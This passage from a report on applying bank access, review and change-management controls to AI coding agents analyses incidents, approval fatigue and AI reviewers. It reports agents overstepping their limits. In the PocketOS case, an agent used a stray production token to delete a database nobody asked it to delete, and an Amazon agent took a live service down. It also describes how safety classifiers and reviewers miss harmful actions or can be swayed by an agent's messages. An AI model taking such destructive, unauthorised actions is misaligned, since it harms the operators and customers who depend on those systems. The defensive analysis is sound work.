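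Amazon's shopping website then had four high-severity incidents in one week in March, including one in which shoppers could not check out for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). An internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the document, reported that someone had removed the phrase before the meeting.

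In a second rebuttal, Amazon accepts that one of the incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that AWS was not affected.

Restricting the tool's access would not have prevented this incident, because a person with legitimate rights carried out the tool's advice. A bank would have to rely on change management and on a second engineer who checked the advice against a source other than the wiki it came from. Amazon's explanation also points to an ordinary access problem, because its systems let the engineer's mistake have a "broader impact than it should have".

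Reports of what Amazon changed after these outages conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deployment.

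The denial and the reset are compatible if the reset applied to all changes, whether a person or an AI tool wrote them. Such a rule would also be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to check whether an engineer had used AI. Still, the only new approval rule Amazon has confirmed is the one at AWS for production access.

By June, Amazon's top security engineer was arguing that human review of AI breaks down with repetition because people are "not terribly consistent" (Hembree, 2026, *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*). The AWS approval rule may still be useful, since requests for production access are presumably much rarer than the individual steps an agent takes.

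In October, Amazon revised its guideline on the role of software engineers to stress that the outcome matters most, whichever tools they use (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). The revised guideline fits the company's description of the Kiro outage as user error. It also resembles Deutsche Bank's policy of holding developers responsible for the code they commit, and has the same weakness on live systems.

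### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud company. Most of what is known about the deletion comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote before the recovery.

- **Friday 24 April 2026, afternoon.** Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test system. It met a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It looked for a token that would let it do so, found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single request. The production database and its backups disappeared in nine seconds.
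- **Within ten minutes.** Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".
- **Saturday 25 April.** People arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.
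- **Monday 27 April.** Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026)).

The deletion almost certainly happened on 24 April. Crane wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) shows his post dated 25 April. Some later entries use 27 April, the day of the recovery.

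The length of the disruption is less clear. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane wrote that 30 hours had passed since the deletion. His customers were already working again by then, so they had no system for less than 30 hours. They were still missing three months of records, which they did not get back until the Monday.

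In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Crane is the only source for what the agent was working on and why it deleted the volume. Tom's Hardware, writing on 27 April or soon after, had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked the agent to explain the deletion, it answered that it had guessed only staging would be affected and that it had broken the rules in its instructions. This answer is weak evidence of what happened, for the same reason that the rationales logged by BNY's agents are. The rule the agent quoted was about destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and did not mention cloud storage, though a person would have understood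 its intention. But even a perfectly worded rule would have been only text for the model to follow, and Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

### The token, the missing delay and the backups

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. He complains that Railway does not let users restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource, so each token is "effectively root", with unlimited rights.

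Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens. Customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but Crane's covered his whole account. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are restricted in where they work, while Crane also wanted to restrict what a token could do. The difference matters because the domains in question probably belonged to the live service. If so, a token limited to the production environment would have been narrow by Railway's standards and might still have been able to delete the production database. Railway also has detailed permissions, but designed them for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

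When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing systems, Railway waited 48 hours before deleting it. When a program requested the deletion through the API, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Knight Capital's order checks had a similar flaw, since they all came before the router that generated the bad orders. Railway has now applied the 48-hour delay to the API too.

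A delay is a better safeguard against agents than an on-screen confirmation, because an agent that has decided to delete something can also confirm the deletion. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. That would work as well as a delay if the agent couldn't read the messages, but it would interrupt every automated process that deletes volumes for good reasons, while a delay would barely affect them.

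Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, because Railway stored them in the volume itself. Its documentation warned that wiping a volume would do this. Such a backup can help after a bad software update but not after the loss of the volume. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site in case of fires or hardware failures. Singapore's MAS expects a backup before each change to production, but a bank that stored that backup in the same volume would have lost it in this deletion too.

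Even the disaster backups have limits. On Railway's support forum, in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume, and Railway maintains safeguards for that. If the agent had logged in to the database and emptied the tables, Crane might not have recovered the data.

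### What each control would have prevented

The table applies the main bank controls to both incidents, assuming that the employees' account of Kiro is correct.

| Control | Kiro outage | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Would have stopped it, if the role could not delete the environment | Would have stopped it, if the token could only change domains |
| Segregation of duties | Probably would have stopped it, if a colleague saw the deletion itself | Only if Railway had enforced the second approval |
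| Separate environments | Little help, since the agent was there to change production | Would have stopped it, if no production token was within the agent's reach |
| Delayed deletion | Might have shortened the outage | Would have allowed an immediate undo |
| Separate backups | Little help, since nobody has reported lost data | Saved the data, but slowly |

#### Least privilege

Narrower permissions are the control most likely to have prevented the Amazon outage, because both sides agree that the engineer's rights were too broad. A role can allow changes to an environment without allowing anyone to delete it. With such a role, the agent would have received an error and had to look for another repair or ask for help. The restriction would also block a common repair method, since engineers often fix cloud systems by deleting and recreating a component. A bank could handle this by granting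 the right to delete one named component for one task.

At PocketOS, narrowing the rights of the agent's own account would not have helped, because the agent used a token created for another purpose. The bank control has to cover the token itself and the files the agent can read. Access recertification could have helped if the reviewer had noticed that a token meant for web domains gave access to the entire account. Short-lived credentials, which OSFI suggests for agents, would have been more reliable, because the agent could not have used a token that had expired after the last domain change.

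#### Segregation of duties

A colleague who saw a request to delete a live environment would probably have questioned it. If the request had read "repair the cost report settings", approving it would have seemed reasonable, so the approver needs to see the deletion itself. Even a careful reviewer might have approved the deletion, believing that recreating the environment would take ten minutes instead of 13 hours. An approver therefore also needs an estimate of how long the service will be down and a tested way to undo the change, both of which change management is supposed to provide.

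Requiring a second programmer's approval in PocketOS's code repository would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent never submitted a change there. It sent its request directly to Railway, which accepted it because the token was valid. A second approval would have worked only if Railway had required it or PocketOS had kept the token with someone else.

Requiring Crane's own approval would have been enough here, without an independent second person, because he had not asked for the deletion and would surely have refused it. That falls short of Singapore's "never alone" rule, but it would have been a check on the agent, if not on the person. Crane does not mention whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands.

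Watching the agent would not have helped, because the deletion took only nine seconds.

#### Separate environments

The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, but the separation from production failed because the agent could open a file containing a production token. At an EU bank, that would break DORA's rule on separate environments, even if the bank had carefully separated its servers.

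Separate Railway accounts for staging and production would not have been enough either, because the agent would still have found the production account's token. PocketOS would have had to run the agent on a machine, or in an isolated part of one, that contained no production credentials.

Preventing the agent from accessing production credentials is the first control to consider, because it costs little and works regardless of which actions the agent attempts.

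At Amazon, separate environments would have helped much less, because the engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live service. They could have tried the repair on a test copy first, which would have shown that it took the service down. A stricter policy would keep both agents and engineers from running commands in production. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't have that ability. In the payments example, only the release tool changes the live servers, so an agent could at most have proposed a harmful change.

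### How far two cases support a general claim

If the reports are right, the two incidents show that an agent with access to production can make a deletion that nobody asked for, but not how often this happens. The Kiro outage became public only because employees talked to a newspaper two months later, and the PocketOS deletion only because the company's founder wrote an angry post. Cases where an agent refuses to use a stray token, or where a company quietly repairs a deletion, go unreported.

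Incident databases collect more cases, but they mostly have the same problem because they rely on published reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) has five reports on Kiro. Three are news stories based on the Financial Times's article, one is a blog post and one is Amazon's rebuttal, so they are not five independent confirmations. The description uses cautious words such as "allegedly", but an automated classification on the same page lists AI as the main cause, which Amazon disputes.

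The OECD incident monitor's entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, has more serious faults. Its AI-written summary still records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. The entry also lists PocketOS, a car rental software company, under real estate. Totals by industry or damage based on such entries would be unreliable.

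*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, has the largest count, listing 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That makes it hard to dismiss the Amazon and PocketOS incidents as flukes. But Cyera sells protection against such damage, and its count can't show how common the damage is without the number of agents in use. Assuming one case per agent, 188 cases would be nearly 2% of 10,000 agents, but only about one in 53,000 if there were ten million.

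The cases also do not show that agents are more dangerous than people or older software. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though it published no figures. A much wider AWS disruption in October 2025 began when a fault in conventional automation erased the address of a database service. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) warns that blaming every outage on AI hides the actual mechanism. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many production changes agents and people each make, and how many go wrong.

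Banks could help supply these numbers. EU banks already have to report major technology incidents to their supervisors, and BaFin has suggested labelling those that involve AI. If a supervisor also asked banks how many changes their agents had made, it could publish an incident rate without naming any bank.

Until then, the cases justify some controls better than others. Removing production tokens from developers' machines and delaying deletions by 48 hours are cheap, so a bank has good reason to do both even if such accidents are very rare. Requiring a second person to approve every change an agent makes is expensive, and whether it is worth the money depends on how often agents make serious mistakes and how many of them that person would catch.

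## Whether a second approval catches errors: Citibank's Revlon payment and experiments with AI reviewers

Segregation of duties catches errors only if the second person looks at the work and judges it independently. An approval log proves neither.

### Three approvals for one mistaken payment

In August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a payment that sent about $894 million of the bank's own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. According to the Second Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August it was supposed to pass on only interest.

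Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one that day, so staff had to rebuild the loan in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software. The easiest way was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The lenders would get their interest, and the principal would stay at the bank in an internal "wash account".

Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people:

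1. The maker, who worked for the Indian contractor Wipro, entered the payment.
2. The checker, a Wipro team manager who had given the maker the task, verified it.
3. The approver, a Citibank senior manager in Delaware, made the final check.

Flexcube sent money out of the bank by default. To prevent this, staff had to name the wash account in three separate fields. The maker filled in only the field for principal, and all three men wrongly believed that this was enough. The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount, and some money was supposed to leave.

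The checker and the approver apparently did look at the payment. They found the wash account in the field where they expected it, so checking that field more carefully would not have helped. A fourth reviewer with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. But anyone who compared the total leaving the bank with the interest Revlon had just sent would have seen the error, even without understanding the three fields.

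Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Managers for lenders that had received about $500 million refused to return it. A trial court let them keep the money under a New York rule that can protect a creditor who receives money it is owed, even if the payer sent it by mistake. The appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not due for another three years. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, more than two years after the payment, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

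### How people respond to an agent's requests

Citibank's staff approved one large payment, but a developer using a coding agent may have to approve hundreds of small actions a day. The resulting habit of clicking "allow" is called approval fatigue.

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99%.

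An experiment in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block each action, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

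The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

According to the published counts, the testers would also have added little to the classifier. It missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

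Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison, and the testers were not protecting their own systems. A release engineer at a bank has more to lose and sees fewer requests, so she would probably catch more than 13.6%. Still, low stakes alone don't explain why the testers did worse as a session went on.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 48% of command-line users have set rules that allow any or almost any command. This may be a sensible way for users to save time, but a bank that relies on the prompts as a control would no longer have their approvals.

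### Reviewers with more code to read

Reviewing finished code differs from approving commands, because the reviewer can take her time and nothing has happened yet. But the more code AI writes, the less time she has for each change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief wanted developers to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before they enter the main copy of the code) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Approvals without any comment also doubled.

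The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and fixes after release didn't become more common. This is a good reason not to assume that brief reviews are bad. AI reviewers may have caught the faults, or the changes may not have needed much discussion. But these measures include only faults that somebody noticed, and a payments bug that occurs once in a million transfers could stay hidden for months.

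Public code has a similar problem. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found that 61% had no recorded review. That figure is misleading on its own, because people were about equally likely to skip reviewing human-written changes. Within the same projects, 30% of AI-written changes had at least one human reviewer, compared with 31% of human-written ones.

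The content of reviewers' comments differed more. In those shared projects, about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A bank that counts comments as proof of independent review would therefore be counting some instructions to the AI that wrote the change.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that changes written jointly by a person and an AI received the least review. Of the joint changes that projects accepted, 79% had no outside review or comment. The paper suggests that these changes may be easier, but reviewers may also relax when they see a colleague's name. This second possibility matters for banks whose agents work under developers' logins, because the reviewer may not know that an agent wrote the code.

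People may also be reviewing code less closely in general. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter and found that reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell, even for changes with no detectable use of AI.

However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds might mean that reviewers are more careful or that the code needs more corrections. Either way, people who do engage with AI-written code don't necessarily approve it without scrutiny.

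### What a reviewer with the same blind spots is worth

If people can't keep up with approvals, a bank could use an AI model as the second approver. Its value depends on how many mistakes it catches and whether it misses the same ones as the author.

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes to the payments service and 50 of them are harmful. An independent reviewer who misses 20% of the harmful changes would let 10 through, while a reviewer who shares the author's blind spots and misses 60% would let 30 through. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to show the effect.

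| Who reviews the 1,000 changes | Harmful changes that get through | Share of all changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 5% |
| One independent reviewer | 10 | 1% |
| One reviewer with the author's blind spots | 30 | 3% |
| Two reviewers, independent of the author and of each other | 2 | 0.2% |
| Two reviewers who both miss the same 30 changes | 30 | 3% |

The last row resembles Citibank's payment, where the extra approvers contributed no new knowledge. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the harmful changes, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, would let 43 through.

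AI models share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance.

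Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies, so buying from another company only partly solves the problem. A bank that pairs the two best models on the market may get less independence than it expects. When one model marked another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

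A simple formula shows what such overlap does to a panel of reviewers. If *n* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their votes are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, that should have happened on less than one item in the entire test.

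*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat better result for ten other judges, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Two versions of one model that differed only in the random starting point of their training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Using different models therefore helps, but a unanimous vote from ten judges is still much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

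These tests mostly concern questions and judgements. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested programs, repeating a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Coding agents using 23 models wrote versions of a missile-defence program in three programming languages, all from the same specification. The 48 versions that passed a first screening then ran on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 times if their failures had been independent.

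Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. They had to find the smallest circle enclosing three points but instead drew the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. Changing the language or the agent didn't reliably prevent the mistake.

Ron and colleagues also had three programs vote on each answer, which cut average failures by about two thirds, from 387 to 131 per million cases. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times and accounted for over half of all failures. Voting didn't help when two of the three programs made the geometric mistake. AI reviewers are probably also more useful against an agent's individual mistakes than against errors that most models make.

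### How well AI reviewers find defects in code

A model might also review its own code more leniently because it prefers that code. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested for such a preference by having models choose between two solutions to short programming problems without being told which model had written each. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over one by DeepSeek's model 75% of the time, while two other models chose Claude's about 64% of the time.

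The difference came mostly from how the code was presented. Claude Haiku favored code with written explanations, regardless of its source, and DeepSeek's model, which writes terse code, chose the other model's solution in every pairing. The researchers found no significant preference for a model's own work after they gave all the code the same style. A bank could also standardize code style before an AI review, but this would not help the reviewer catch the kinds of errors it tends to miss.

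The choice of reviewer matters more. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer could rewrite the code but not run it. The table shows how many final solutions passed the tests.

| Author | No review | GPT-5.5 reviews | Claude reviews |
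|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably, so it almost certainly caught some of its mistakes. But when it reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three and broke 13. It made the code worse, despite coming from a different company, because it was weaker at programming than Claude.

Banks can avoid this harm by letting the reviewer reject a change but not rewrite it. Segregation of duties already requires this, since a reviewer who rewrites the code becomes an author, leaving the final version unreviewed.

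A second reviewer may help because it differs from the first or because it is better, and these effects are hard to separate. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documents written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model, in fresh sessions, found 42.7% of the errors between them. Replacing one of these with a review by another company's model raised that to 56.7%, which still left more than four errors in ten undetected. Two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from combining different models.

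In other tests, AI reviewers caught a much higher share of errors but also rejected correct work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

If 50 of 1,000 changes are harmful, a reviewer that misses 3.5% of them catches about 48. If it also rejects 2% of the good changes, it raises 19 false alarms, few enough for people to look into. If it rejects 59% of the good changes, it raises about 560 false alarms, and fewer than one in twelve of its rejections is justified. Developers would soon learn to override it, much as users learn to click through permission prompts.

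Asking the model to be more thorough may not help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make models criticise correct code more. A bank therefore has to test an AI reviewer on both good and bad changes before relying on its results.

### Fewer approvals and more fixed checks

For many users, Claude Code now works by default roughly as ASD advises, reserving approval for actions where a mistake would be serious. A classifier lets routine actions through and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

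Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm, but the difference is in the same direction.

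Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful. The classifier blocks 89% of the harmful ones, as in the experiment, and 0.4% of the harmless ones, the rate Anthropic measured on 10,000 of its employees' real actions. A person who reviews only the blocked actions gets about 48 requests instead of 1,000, and more than nine in ten are harmful, so she has a reason to read each one carefully. But five or six harmful actions go ahead without anyone seeing them.

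The March tests suggest that the classifier could miss more in practice. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In these cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's history. A bank should therefore send every irreversible action in production to a person, even if the classifier does not flag it. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

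Approvers need requests they can judge, as well as fewer of them. Testers who had seen few prompts still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some surely just want a different plan, but they can at least see from a plan what the agent is trying to do. For the payments patch, "release version 4.2, which changes how every retry works" would be much easier to judge than a list of file names.

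What the reviewer doesn't see matters just as much. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations before the classifier judges an action, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve. The classifier did worse on the overreaching actions when it saw the agent's messages and tool results. A bank could apply this to human approvers by having them read the change before the agent's summary.

Fixed automated checks apply the same rule every time, so they aren't subject to fatigue or persuasion. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), researchers planted 65 defects in scientific code. Fixed checks stopped 18, and an AI reviewer stopped 46 of the remaining 47. Other models in the same role caught 31 to 46 defects and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of 69 sound changes. Adding an AI reviewer therefore stopped many more defects than fixed checks alone,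 but its usefulness depended heavily on the model.

Fixed checks miss errors their designers didn't anticipate. In the missile-defence experiment, every program had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial. The shared mistake affected about 419 cases in a million, so those tests had an 8% chance of exposing it. Someone who knew the geometry could have written a single test that caught it.

The best fixed checks therefore compare the result with something the author didn't produce. At Citibank, software could have blocked the bank from sending out more than Revlon had paid in, much like the hard limits on trading algorithms. For the payments patch, a test could cut the connection and count the transfers that arrive at the clearing network. The test would fail a patch that sends a payment twice or not at all, whichever model wrote or reviewed it.

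Some decisions will still need a person. A bank that tests its approvers with deliberately faulty requests could give the same request to two of them separately to learn whether the second catches errors the first misses.

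## Whether other sectors could use the bank rules

Some companies outside banking also have to keep programmers away from live systems. Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to control changes to the software that produces their accounts, and shops that take payment cards have agreed to access rules much like a bank's. No bank supervisor checks the shops, so their case is useful for judging whether such rules can work without one.

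### Company accounts and payment cards

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a listed company's management to assess every year its internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep false figures out of the accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on these controls.

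Auditors want to know who can change the software that produces a company's financial accounts, although the Act doesn't mention programmers or production. Suppose a retailer's sales system calculates its monthly revenue. A developer with production access could make the system count some of next month's orders early, so that the company meets its target. An auditor would get a list of every account that can release code to the system and look for developers on it. She would also check a sample of the year's releases to see that each has a test result and an approval from someone other than the author.

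A company has a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that a material error in its accounts would go unnoticed. Management must disclose the weakness to investors and cannot declare the controls effective. The chief executive and chief financial officer also personally certify the company's reports, and knowingly making a false certification can be a crime.

This audit would probably catch an agent whose account can both write and release the sales code. It would not catch an agent that can delete the staff rota, because the financial accounts would still be correct.

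US auditing standards let auditors rely on a fully automated control without repeating last year's tests, provided that nobody has changed the program and the controls over changes and access still work. That makes sense for a program that rejects every invoice without an order number, but it suits an AI agent badly because the agent may treat the same invoice differently on different days. An auditor should test the agent as she would a clerk, with a sample from the whole year.

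The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) comes from a council founded by five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard. The card companies impose it on the banks that process card payments, and those banks impose it on merchants by contract. The largest merchants undergo a formal assessment every year, while small ones usually assess themselves with a questionnaire. A merchant that doesn't comply may have to pay fines, and in the worst case it loses the right to take cards, which could force an online shop to close.

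The current version of PCI DSS covers software accounts in more detail than most of the bank rules do. Merchants must give these accounts only the access they need and review that access at intervals justified by a risk analysis. If an account allows interactive login, nobody may write its password into a script or configuration file. The agent at PocketOS found its token in a stray file of this kind, but a rule about passwords might not cover a token that works only through an API.

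Merchants may use a software account interactively only in exceptional circumstances, for a limited time and with management's approval, and they must be able to trace every action to an individual user. The rule was presumably meant for administrators who borrow such an account, but an agent with a command line could use one all day. Read strictly, the rule would require the merchant to trace each of the agent's commands to a person, which goes further than DORA's technical standard. A merchant could reply that the rule doesn't cover agents, because only people log in interactively and an agent is software using a software account.

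PCI DSS has the same gap in code review as the payments patch. If a merchant reviews code by hand, the reviewer must be someone other than the author, so a developer who launches an agent can review the code it writes.

### General guidance on agents

ASD and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, published their May 2026 paper for organisations of every kind. Its strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that releases the payments patch, and probably BNY's payments agents too. But ASD and its partners also recommend human approval for agents' high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if agents never attempted any. They also recommend deploying agents in phases, with more access and autonomy as the agents prove reliable, so the limit is probably best understood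 as a starting point.

ASD's main addition to the bank rules is that a central service should verify an agent's identity and authorisation at every request. Banks check an agent's rights only when they grant them and at each review. In one of ASD's hypothetical examples, an organisation adds an outside company's scheduling component to an agent that handles support tickets, and gives the component broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on permission decisions from start-up, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. A six-monthly access review might find the excessive rights, but probably not in time to stop the attack.

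Some of ASD's other recommendations would fit fairly easily into a bank's procedures. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should have to approve any request to delete one. An agent that is unsure what to do should stop and refer the matter to someone.

The paper is only advice, however, and it leaves out the details that make bank rules easy to check. For example, ASD wants organisations to "periodically" compare their register of agents with the agents actually running, but it doesn't give an interval. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) nevertheless advises the firm's clients to expect rising compliance demands and to build "defensible records" of what they have done about the risks. A company that ignored ASD's advice and then lost its customers' data could find that decision hard to explain in court.

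Much of NIST's technical work on AI agents is unfinished. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative early in the year and planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption, including in finance. CIO Dive reports that the NIST centre responsible works with industry on voluntary security standards and has asked the public which technical controls are available for agents.

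The NCCoE's concept paper on agent identity drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In the paper, the NCCoE asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Bank rules are written as if this were possible. The NCCoE also asks what should happen when an agent combines information from several sources, since the result may be more sensitive than any of its parts. One of its three proposed use cases is software development and deployment, which covers the payments patch. The first stage would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it won't help a bank whose customers send their own agents.

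In September, NIST issued final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). In October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series that Fisher and Galluzzo began.

The project closest to a rulebook is NIST's set of "control overlays". An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and adapts them to one kind of system. US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, which includes least privilege, separation of duties and control over changes. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned overlays for single agents, for several agents working together and for AI developers. So far NIST has released a detailed outline only for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. The agent overlays could be very useful once they exist,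 because assessors already know the catalogue.

### How a chain of agents passes on authority

An agent can start other agents and give them part of its work, so authority that began with one person may pass through several programs. Bank rules have little on this, because a clerk who asks a colleague for help doesn't normally hand over her login. For the payments patch, a well-designed chain could work as follows:

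1. The developer launches a coding agent. The bank's identity service gives the agent a token that names them both and lets the agent edit the working copy and run tests until five o'clock.
2. The coding agent wants a second agent to run the tests. It shows its token to the identity service and asks for a narrower one.
3. The service confirms that the coding agent has the rights it wants to pass on. It issues a token that names the developer and both agents, allows only testing and expires after twenty minutes.
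4. The test agent presents this token to the test system, which logs all three names.
5. If the bank withdraws the developer's access, the service issues no more tokens for this chain, and the test agent loses its access within twenty minutes.

Fisher and Galluzzo point to emerging specifications, such as Transaction Tokens, that are meant to narrow authority at each handover. ASD wants delegations to expire and to have a recorded chain of grants, and it would forbid agents from changing their own privileges.

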